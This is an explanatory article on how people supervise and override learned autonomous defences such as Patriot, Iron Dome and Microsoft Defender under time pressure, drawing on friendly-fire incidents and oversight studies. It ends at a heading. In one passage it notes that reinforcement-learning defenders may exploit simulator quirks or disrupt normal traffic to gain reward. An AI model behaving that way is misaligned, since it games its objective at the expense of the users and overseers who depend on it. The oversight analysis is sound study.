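# Human override of learned autonomous defensive systems under time pressure

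## What a learned defensive system is and what its supervisor does

A learned defensive system uses a model trained on data or in simulation to do at least part of the classifying, prioritising or responding. It faces fast attacks, such as ballistic missiles, small drones and intruders spreading through a computer network. Machines can respond to these attacks faster than people can, so armed forces and companies let them act with little human involvement and assign a person to watch them. That person should step in if the system is about to shoot at a friendly aircraft or cuts a healthy computer off from its network. An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing or is about to do.

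Engineers and psychologists studied this arrangement long before machine learning entered it. The best-documented case is Patriot, the ground-based air and missile defence system that the US Army first fielded in January 1984. Programmers wrote the engagement logic of both Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, as explicit rules. Most of what is known about supervising a fast automated defence in combat therefore comes from rule-based systems, and applying each finding to learned systems needs its own justification.

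### A missile engagement

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) divides a Patriot engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working with the system in the late 1970s. In more detail, the sequence starts when the radar detects an object. The computer joins successive radar returns into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and heading. It then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew can add information the radar lacks, and they apply the rules of engagement to decide whether the object is hostile and a valid target.

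The next step is the decision to fire. A launcher sends up an interceptor, which steers towards the target. An operator can still abort it in flight. The current PAC-3 interceptor switches to its own seeker as it approaches and destroys the target by hitting it. Afterwards the crew assess the result and consider whether to fire again.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system launches only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator halts the engagement. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) puts the time for that veto at about 15 seconds. The Army had a good reason to want automatic mode. Hawley argues that engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and too brief a process for a person to take part in every step, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried.

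One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s designed to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered air, where the computer is much more likely to misclassify a track. The mode is also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement as it unfolds.

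An error early in the sequence affects the steps that follow. If the computer labels a friendly jet or a burst of radar interference as a missile, every later step can work as designed and still end in friendly fire, as happened twice in Iraq in 2003.

### A network engagement

Software that defends computer networks goes through much the same steps. In November 2022, Microsoft introduced a feature called automatic attack disruption in Defender, its security product for organisations. The software takes raw signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications and correlates them into a single incident, roughly the counterpart of a radar track. It then works out which devices and accounts the attacker is using to spread. When confidence is high enough, it acts. Microsoft says it can disable an account, or "contain" or "isolate" a device.

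Containing a device and isolating it work in opposite ways, as trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) explains. When Defender contains a laptop, the other machines running Defender block communication with it, so containment works even against a device without Defender. When Defender isolates a laptop, the software on the laptop itself cuts almost all traffic but keeps a connection to Microsoft's security service. Automatic isolation was released as a preview in May 2026 and covers only end-user workstations. For a server that a whole organisation depends on, such as a domain controller, which handles logins, Defender blocks particular ports and directions of traffic, because cutting the server off could do more harm than the attack.

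People assess the system's actions. A yellow banner marks the incident on the analyst's screen, and the action appears in a central log. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the analyst can release a contained device or re-enable a disabled account from there once the investigation is complete.

A human overrides the isolation by reversing it afterwards, with no approval beforehand and no 15-second window to veto it. This is a large advantage over missile defence, where an operator can abort an interceptor but cannot undo an impact. However, reversal may be delayed, and trackr.live asks defenders to plan for a critical machine being wrongly isolated when its user cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes. Organisations can also exclude particular devices in advance, but Microsoft advises against it because each exclusion leaves a gap in the defence.

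### Where learning enters

Learned models do much of the detecting and classifying in Defender. Microsoft lists graph models (which represent machines and accounts as linked points), boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Their training data includes signals from Defender's products, threat intelligence and past incidents.

Patriot's classifications come from a different kind of software. ARI, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, borrows a journalist's description of Aegis and Patriot as "deterministic IF-THEN codes". A given input yields a given output, and engineers can trace why. A large learned model offers no such condition to look up. Training has adjusted a great many numerical weights until the outputs fitted the examples, and the decision rule, so far as there is one, is spread across all of them. (Some learned models, a small decision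 tree for instance, stay readable. Neural networks and big ensembles of trees generally don't.)

Written rules can also be unsafe. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms, which involved no machine learning, "brittle" because they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. But written rules are easier to fix than learned models, because engineers who find a bad rule can point to it, warn crews about it and change it. ARI is concerned that learned models can be confidently wrong once conditions drift from the training data, with no sign to the operator. Its example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse over Russia or Germany. ARI is arguing for legislation and overstates the contrast a little, since old military software can also be hard to trace in practice, but its main point seems right.

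Reinforcement learning takes a further step away from written rules. Nobody supplies examples of correct answers. An agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, so as to collect more reward. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists to describe how researchers build such agents for networks. Formally, the task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another, the rewards R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

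G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where r is the reward at each step and a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. The agent never observes the whole state of the network. It may get a single bit per computer, showing whether the sensors have detected a compromise.

Hicks and colleagues give typical rewards of −2 when a computer is compromised, −1 for restoring one to a clean state, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. These rewards implicitly determine how readily the agent will act on a possible false alarm. Suppose that the −2 recurs at every step while the compromise lasts, that restoring always works, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving a compromised computer alone for good then carries a total penalty of 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 20. Restoring it carries a penalty of 1 and loses the 0.1 reward for leaving it alone. An agent that can learn nothing more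 by waiting therefore does better to restore whenever the chance of compromise exceeds 1.1/20, or 5.5%, so it will wipe computers that are very probably healthy. Increasing the penalty for restoring from 1 to 5 raises the threshold to about 25%.

A real agent only approximates such a threshold, which is not written anywhere in its code. A supervisor who watches it wipe a healthy machine cannot tell from the action alone whether the agent is malfunctioning or doing what its rewards favour. The training simulator affects the agent's behaviour as much as the rewards. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated ordinary users may learn to defend the network by badly disrupting normal traffic, and that one trained in a crude simulator may exploit the simulator's quirks and then behave unpredictably on a real network.

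There is direct evidence of how narrow the resulting behaviour can be. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, report the winning entry in the first CAGE challenge, a competition to defend a simulated network of 13 computers. The defender could analyse a computer, kill malicious processes or restore the machine, among other things, though not isolate it. The team trained one agent against an attacker that knew the network's layout and another against an attacker that had to explore. Scores are penalties, so closer to zero is better:

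| Defender | Against the informed attacker | Against the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the informed attacker | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained on the exploring attacker | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between the two | −11.01 | −5.84 |

Each specialist did well against the opponent it was trained against and poorly against the other. The controller, also a learned model, largely fixed this by choosing a specialist at every step. But both attackers in the evaluation had appeared in its training, and the only other opponent did nothing. How the controller would perform against a new kind of attacker is unknown.

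The remaining difference between learned and rule-based systems is retraining. Rule-based systems change too, and the Army has upgraded Patriot several times, but engineers can list the rules they altered. Microsoft maintains its models through continuous cycles of engineering and validation rather than fixed releases. After such a cycle, a model may respond differently to a familiar input, and nobody can list every difference. An analyst's sense of when to trust the software may therefore rest partly on experience with a version no longer in use.

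### What is in service in 2026

There is strong public evidence that fielded cyber defences use learned components, but much weaker evidence that fielded defensive weapons do. Secrecy may explain some of the difference.

Microsoft's Defender is a clear example of a learned defensive system, trained in the conventional way on data. Microsoft reports that its detectors for containment actions have a precision of at least 99%, so no more than about one containment in a hundred should hit something the attacker was not using. As trackr.live points out, this figure is a standard for the detectors and doesn't limit the error rate inside any one organisation, and Microsoft has not published an overall false positive rate. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them broadly.

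Reinforcement-learning defenders are still at the research stage. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) may describe the most realistic trial so far. The Norwegian researchers trained a prototype agent in a simple simulation, then ran it on a real Milrem THeMIS, a military ground vehicle of a type that Ukraine uses. The agent had to restore tampered components so that the vehicle could finish its mission. The researchers assumed that something else had already detected the attack, so the trial did not test detection, where many errors would start.

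Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that in September 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit was still inviting companies to supply software that fuses sensor data into a picture of space and missile threats. Existing tools, according to the solicitation, struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. They should take the form of alerts with confidence scores that either a human analyst or an automated process can use. Northrop Grumman and BAE have each teamed up with an AI company to bring AI into missile defence, but neither these partnerships nor the solicitation shows that a fielded interceptor battery uses a learned classifier.

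Defences against drones are closer to being learned systems in operational use. The US military bought $5.2 million worth of Bumblebee V2 interceptor drones in January 2026, with deliveries due to begin in March (DVIDS, *JIATF-401 Acquires Advanced Kinetic Counter-Drone System to Enhance Warfighter Lethality*, 2026). When paratroopers first tried the system in April, it was still a prototype and its autonomous target identification was still under development (CUAS Hub, *U.S. Army paratroopers test Bumblebee V2 counter-drone system*, 2026). That month, in a live Army demonstration, an autonomous sensor on one platform classified a drone and sent an engagement order to an autonomous weapon on another (ExecutiveGov, 2026). However, an autonomous system is not necessarily a learned one, and a demonstration is some way from deployment. The Pentagon does have a well-known learned system in operational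 use, Project Maven, which picks out objects in drone footage, but it helps to find targets and is not a defence.

### The supervisor's job

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes from time to time, however the machine's behaviour is produced. Cummings and colleagues stress that the operator exchanges feedback and commands only intermittently with the computer that runs the process. The operator of a Patriot system in automatic mode is a supervisor in this sense, but an anti-aircraft gunner who aims and fires is not.

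In consent mode the system acts only if a person approves, whereas in veto mode it acts unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does not respond, the system lets an attack through in consent mode and fires in veto mode.

To use either mode well, the supervisor needs situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A Patriot operator might see a fast track descending towards the battery, understand that it could be an allied jet returning to base, and expect it to turn away within seconds. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) point out in *The Human Side of Automation* that automation does not remove the need for understanding and projection. Poor design can make both harder to maintain.

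### Levels and stages of automation

Many arrangements lie between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to a machine. The usual scale for them comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a later version by Sheridan, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
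|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Patriot, semi-automatic (consent mode) |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Patriot, automatic (veto mode) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Defender's automatic isolation |
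| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | |

Patriot's two modes are adjacent on this scale, but switching to automatic is a large change for the crew because the system then fires unless they stop it, instead of waiting for their approval. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches to automatic for a ballistic missile as trading control, since the computer takes over the task. Under shared control, the operator and computer would each handle part of it at the same time. The scale also rates only the crew's nominal control. Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", even if the crew has a formal veto.

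A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels, and in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating automation separately at four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Patriot's two modes look almost identical under this scheme. In both, the radar gathers the information, the computer classifies the track while the crew add context, and the missile guides itself after launch. They differ at the third stage, where semi-automatic mode requires a person's approval and automatic mode does not.

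This matters for learned systems because a trained classifier belongs to the second stage, which stays as automated as before when a weapon is put in consent mode. An operator who approves a launch because the screen shows a hostile missile controls the launch but not the classification behind it. To catch a wrong classification, the operator needs some reason to doubt it and must act on that doubt in time. The time budget runs from the first moment a person could know of a decision to the last moment an override would work. For a Patriot launch in automatic mode, it includes the veto period and however much of the interceptor's flight still allows an abort. For an isolated laptop, it runs until the isolation has done the harm that the override should prevent. In both cases, effective supervision depends on whether the supervisor can detect an error, judge it correctly and act within the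 time budget.

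## What makes an override effective

An effective override is correct and takes effect before the harm it should prevent. The supervisor must have evidence the system lacks or has misused, judge that evidence correctly, have the authority and a working control to intervene, and act while the harm can still be prevented.

### Evidence, judgement, authority and time

A person who sees only the system's conclusion can accept or reject it but cannot check it. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the soldiers had little information with which to check that classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so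 they reached headquarters by radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The friend-or-foe system, in which an aircraft answers a coded radio challenge, also failed.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, considers an operator who supervises an autonomous agent that changes a network's firewall rules. Dykstra argues, without experimental evidence, that the agent may produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what caused the action. An operator who reads it may feel that they have checked the decision when they have learned nothing independent of the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a person monitoring a system needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Such a signal is hard to find for a reinforcement-learning agent whose normal behaviour may include wiping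 healthy computers.

Evidence helps only if the operator weighs it. Later in the same war, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 died after a Patriot system classified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes.

To judge well, an operator has to understand both the system and the airspace. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choices. They add that operators should be able to abort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) instead lists causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting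 intentions. The first two roughly correspond to control and evidence. The last two are easier to overlook, but an operator who is exhausted or mainly wants the shift to end can let an error through despite having every other advantage.

A supervisor can see an error and still be unable to correct it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation holds people answerable for outcomes that it gives them no power to change. Even formal power may not be enough. *Data Governance* calls for overseers to know that they may override and to be able to do so without harming their careers. An analyst whose manager counts closed incidents per shift has a reason to leave a dubious isolation in place. The control also has to work when it is needed. An analyst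 cannot use a release button, for example, if the defence has just disabled the analyst's own account.

Finally, the override has to arrive in time. If a Patriot operator recognises a friendly jet when the interceptor is already too close for an abort command to take effect, the jet will be lost even if the operator has the authority to abort and presses the correct button. In computer network defence, however, a late override can still limit the harm.

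Because an override needs all four, its chance of success is a product:

P(effective) = P(evidence) × P(correct judgement, given evidence) × P(able to act, given both) × P(in time, given the rest)

If each factor were 90%, the supervisor would stop only about 66% of the system's errors. Engineers can estimate the last factor from logs, but the first two are harder to measure because logs rarely record what a person understood.

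### The four outcomes

When a system is about to act and a person can stop it, there are four possible results.

| | Supervisor stops the action | Supervisor lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **System is wrong** | Correct override | Missed error |
| **System is right** | False override | Correct non-intervention |

A correct decision to stop the system counts as a missed error if it comes too late. In veto mode, a supervisor who never reacts produces only missed errors and correct non-interventions. In consent mode, a supervisor who never reacts blocks every action, and blocking a correct action does the same damage as a false override.

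Attempts to reduce missed errors tend to increase false overrides, because correct behaviour can resemble an error. Signal detection theory is a standard account of how observers separate a signal from noise that resembles it. For an override, the signal is an error by the system and the noise is correct behaviour that looks odd. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. In its account, they search for cues that something is wrong, and a poor interface, too little time or gaps in training can hide those cues.

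If each decision is scored by how suspicious it looks to the supervisor, the scores for correct and wrong decisions form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for the wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′. At d′ = 0 the supervisor is guessing. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) used a d′ of 1 for a poor detector and 2.3 for a good one in its experiments.

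The supervisor also has a criterion, the score above which they intervene. If they lower it, they catch more errors but also stop more correct actions. Raising it has the opposite effect. To catch more errors while stopping fewer correct actions, they need a higher d′, which comes from better evidence or better judgement.

### When stopping is worth it

Where the criterion should lie depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong in the case at hand, Cw the cost of a wrong action and Cs the cost of stopping a right one. Letting the action proceed has an expected cost of p × Cw, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cs. The supervisor should therefore stop when

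p × Cw > (1 − p) × Cs

or equivalently when p exceeds Cs / (Cw + Cs). If a wrong action costs nine times as much as a needless stop, the supervisor should intervene whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. It would be a mistake to wait until error is more likely than not.

Douer and Meyer give the same rule in the form that signal detection theory uses. In the notation here, the best criterion is

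β = ((1 − P) / P) × (Cs / Cw)

where P is the share of decisions that are wrong before the supervisor looks at any evidence. The evidence has to be at least β times as likely under an error as under correct behaviour. If one decision in a hundred is wrong and Cw is nine times Cs, then β is 11. Evidence that is merely twice as likely under an error should not move the supervisor.

Whether a veto is worth having depends heavily on how often the system errs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and the supervisor stops 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the 990 correct ones. That gives 8 correct overrides and 49.5 false ones, so about six in every seven overrides are mistakes. The veto does more good than harm only if a wrong decision does, on average, more than about 6 times as much harm as stopping a correct one. If engineers improve the system until only 1 decision in 1,000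 is wrong, and the supervisor performs as before, there are 0.8 correct overrides and about 50 false ones, and a wrong decision must do more than about 62 times as much harm.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Correct overrides | False overrides | Veto pays if Cw / Cs exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | about 6.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 49.95 | about 62 |

The supervisor is as skilled as ever, but the better system has left less to catch and just as many correct actions to spoil.

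Software overseers face the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of work that was half correct and half flawed. Showing them a detailed trace of how the work was produced cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The trace was worth showing only if a missed error did at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If one item in a hundred had been flawed and the rates had stayed the same, a missed error would have had to do nearly 1,500 times as much harm.

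The figures of 6.2 and 62 hold only for a supervisor who never adapts. A sensible person who learned that errors were rare would demand stronger evidence before stopping an action. The supervisor in the example has a d′ of about 2.5. If Cw is 6.2 times Cs, the best criterion at that d′ catches only 55% of the errors but stops fewer than 1% of the correct actions. Instead of breaking even, the supervisor then saves the equivalent of about 25 needless stops per 1,000 decisions. But at 1 error in 1,000 and the same ratio of Cw to Cs, even the best criterion saves less than the equivalent of one needless stop per 1,000 decisions.

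In practice the decline may be steeper, because the errors that remain after a system improves are likely to be the hard ones, and the evidence that fooled the system may also fool the person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to outperform imperfect human experts, then have those same experts oversee them.

High stakes can still justify a veto, but not by themselves, because stopping a correct action may do just as much harm as allowing a wrong one. Losing a friendly aircraft with people on board may be far worse than 62 missed shots at a cheap reconnaissance drone. But if the track is a ballistic missile heading for a barracks, Cw and Cs are both counted in lives, and the ratio could be close to 1.

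The value of a veto also depends on where the classifier's errors fall. Citing a Defense Science Board study, Brookings reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 war there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier recognised all nine missiles and mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile reports would then have been wrong, even though it classified 99.99% of aircraft correctly. A veto over missile reports would help even if the supervisor were fairly error-prone.

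This is an argument for using human judgement selectively. *Data Governance* recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value. The US Army took a similar approach with Patriot after 2003. Its manual now requires crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, while they typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode. In network defence, Microsoft's 99% precision standard for containment would mean up to 10 wrong containments in 1,000, the rate in the first row of the table. A veto before each laptop isolation would probably not be worthwhile, because an hour without a laptop does less harm than an attacker loose on the network. A veto might be worthwhile for a server on which a hospital depends.

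The other remedy is to give the supervisor better evidence. If the supervisor in the example could check a separate source and so cut false overrides from 5% to 0.1%, the veto over the better system would be worth having once Cw exceeded 1.25 times Cs, instead of 62 times.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The sensor data from Aegis, the ship's rule-based combat system, were correct, but the crew acted contrary to them.

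The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily until the missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder sent only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use. But the identification supervisor in the ship's combat information centre reported a Mode II military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought the most likely source of that code was a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had left his interrogation equipment pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it.

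From then on the aircraft remained labelled an F-14. The tactical information coordinator announced over the ship's internal net that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. A Navy medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what they expect. One man stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had identified the aircraft as a civilian flight.

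The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat, but General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, put the time he really had to decide at less than one minute.

This case does not fit the definition of an override neatly. Aegis had not proposed to fire or to hold fire, and its designers had never claimed that it could identify types of aircraft. The crew replaced a correct picture with a wrong one and acted on it, rather than stopping a correct action by the machine. Still, the conditions for an effective override show that the failure was in judgement, and that everything else that worked made the error more deadly. The captain had the authority, the controls worked, the correct altitude was on the consoles, and the missiles left in time to hit.

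The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the correct data would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" had he relied on Aegis alone. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude would have changed the decision, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship in combat and had ignored its warnings. Under the cost rule, this means Crowe believed an attack was probable enough to justify firing even without the mistakes. All three were senior US officers judging the conduct of a US warship. Fogarty's "might" seems about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

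A rule that crews should believe the screen might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have helped the Tornado, which the screen mislabeled. The two cases also involve different kinds of information. An altitude is a measurement that a crew member can read off a console, whereas a learned classifier's label is an inference. Supervisors of learned systems will more often face a doubtful inference than a measurement that everyone has overlooked.

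### Iron Dome's false launches

On the night of 25 March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, fired a salvo at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas live-fire exercise in the Gaza Strip. The system had mistaken the bullets for rockets heading for the community of Zikim. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reported 10 interceptors at about $50,000 each, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) put the number at about 20. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, the commander of Israel's air defences, confirmed the core of the account.

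Haimovich blamed "system over-sensitivity" and said that his people had five seconds to decide. The army had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest along the border. In signal detection theory, this is a change in criterion rather than sensitivity, because the new setting made Iron Dome more likely to treat an object as a rocket but no better at telling rockets from bullets. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reported a similar, earlier incident in November 2015, when gunfire triggered a launch after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive. That interceptor exploded in mid-air because it had no target.

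Under the table of outcomes, the 2018 launch is a missed error because the system was wrong and nobody stopped it. Haimovich nevertheless insisted that there had been no human error, and Ahronheim reports that he thought the battery commander had decided properly. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the cost rule largely supports him. Suppose that ten wasted interceptors cost $500,000 and that failing to intercept a real rocket would do $10 million of harm, a figure chosen only for illustration. The commander should then have held fire only if at least 95% sure that the threat was false. With 20 interceptors, the threshold falls to 91%. Probably nobody could become that sure in five seconds.

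A reasonable decision can still leave an error uncaught, so a reviewer who looks only at outcomes will blame the wrong people. It would have been more useful to intervene earlier, when the army chose the setting. The army should have considered more than the price of missiles. Gross describes thousands of people running to shelters, the risk that they would take the next siren less seriously, and Israeli tank fire at two Hamas positions afterwards. It is unclear whether the crew could have held back the later interceptors once the first ones had found nothing.

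The stakes also change with circumstances. Haimovich told Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, that in quiet times he would intercept threats that he would let pass in an emergency, presumably because interceptors are scarcer then. In the accounts of 2018, people had deliberately raised a setting and could lower it again. Retraining a learned system, however, can shift its effective threshold without anyone choosing the new value, and a supervisor may not notice until false launches begin.

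### How much the human contributes

An organisation may want to know whether its supervisor affects outcomes at all. Douer and Meyer proposed a measure of this based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a person makes the final choice, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (the system engages or does not), Y is the machine's classification, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The human share is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the classification.

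The calculated human share fell below 20% when the machine's d′ was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as high. These calculations assumed an ideally rational operator whose information was independent of the machine's. The operator had the final say on every engagement but little influence, because deferring to the machine was almost always the right choice. The share was considerably higher when the operator and the designers weighed the harms of different errors very differently, since even a capable machine needs correcting if it is tuned to the wrong weights.

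In practice, people do not defer so neatly. In the 2019 study, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors and pick out defective items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's result for each item. They varied how well the person and the classifier could tell the items apart.

| Person's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint d′ | Achieved joint d′ |
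|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The second row is worrying for anyone designing a veto. Weak inspectors with a strong classifier should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%, and the pair did worse than the classifier would have done alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to inspectors overrating their own ability. But two equally good detectors did better together (2.6) than either alone (2.3), so a skilled person with separate information added something. The participants were students, 40% of the items were defective, and each rectangle stayed on screen for up to 30 seconds. The classifier was a simulation with fixed error rates, not a learned model. A defence crew would face rarer errors and have much less time, so the general pattern is more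 likely to apply to them than the exact percentages.

A high human share does not prove that supervision is good. If a machine recommends firing half the time and an operator reverses one recommendation in twenty at random, the operator's share is 29%, all of it from random reversals. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the probability of a wrong decision when a person reviews only the cases in which the model is unsure with the probability when people decide everything. For a defensive system, the corresponding comparison would be between the system with its supervisor and the system without one.

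The entropy measure also leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. In their model, an operator who must approve each engagement and one who may veto it can have the same share, because both are free to make any choice. With only five seconds to decide, the two roles are no longer equivalent, because if the operator doesn't respond, the system holds fire when it needs approval but fires when it is only subject to veto.

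## How much time there is and how much people need

Whether an override arrives in time depends on how many seconds the attack and the machine leave the supervisor and how many the supervisor uses.

### Where the seconds go

In a missile battery, the radar, computer and display each take time before a classified track reaches the operator. The operator has to notice the track, judge what it probably is and whether the computer classified it correctly, decide what to do, and press a button. The command then has to reach the launcher or interceptor and take effect.

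Sensing, processing and display are over before the operator can know what the machine has decided, and the delay in the stop command comes after the operator has finished. Let W be the whole window, from the moment the radar could first pick up the object to the point of no return, the last moment at which stopping the action still prevents the harm. The time budget is what remains:

B = W − (sensing + processing + display + stop delay)

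and an override arrives in time only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ B

Engineers can time the machine's steps on a test range. The time the human steps take varies from person to person, and for the same person between a quiet night and a raid. A learned classifier could change both the time available and the time the operator needs. It might label a track sooner, which would leave more time, but the operator might also need longer to judge the label because there is no written rule to recall. Both effects are conjecture. The timing evidence in this section comes from car drivers and an older missile system, so applying it to learned defences is an extrapolation.

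### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. A radar detects a missile 24 km away, and the battery must launch before the missile comes within 9 km. The machine's own steps, including the stop delay, take 10 seconds. A missile flying at v metres per second crosses the 15 km in between in 15,000 / v seconds, so the operator has

15,000 / v − 10 seconds

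| Attack | Whole window | Machine's steps | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 50 s | 10 s | 40 s |
| One missile at 1,000 m/s | 15 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s, all at once | 50 s | 10 s | 40 s in total, 5 s each |

The fast missile flies a little over three times as fast as the slow one but leaves the operator only an eighth of the time, because the machine takes 10 seconds in both cases. Faster processing therefore helps most when time is shortest. Cutting the machine's steps to 5 seconds doubles the operator's time against the fast missile but adds only an eighth against the slow one. At 1,500 m/s the operator has no time to act, so training can't help.

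The figure for eight missiles assumes that the computer handles them all in parallel, while the operator reviews them one at a time and loses no time switching between them. An operator who needs 7 seconds per missile finishes five and runs out of time during the sixth. The system then fires at the last three without a completed review if it is in veto mode, or lets them through if it is in consent mode.

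The example also assumes that the system waits until the last moment to launch. With a real battery, firing earlier has an advantage because it leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. Every second spent waiting for the operator reduces that time.

### Moving the point of no return

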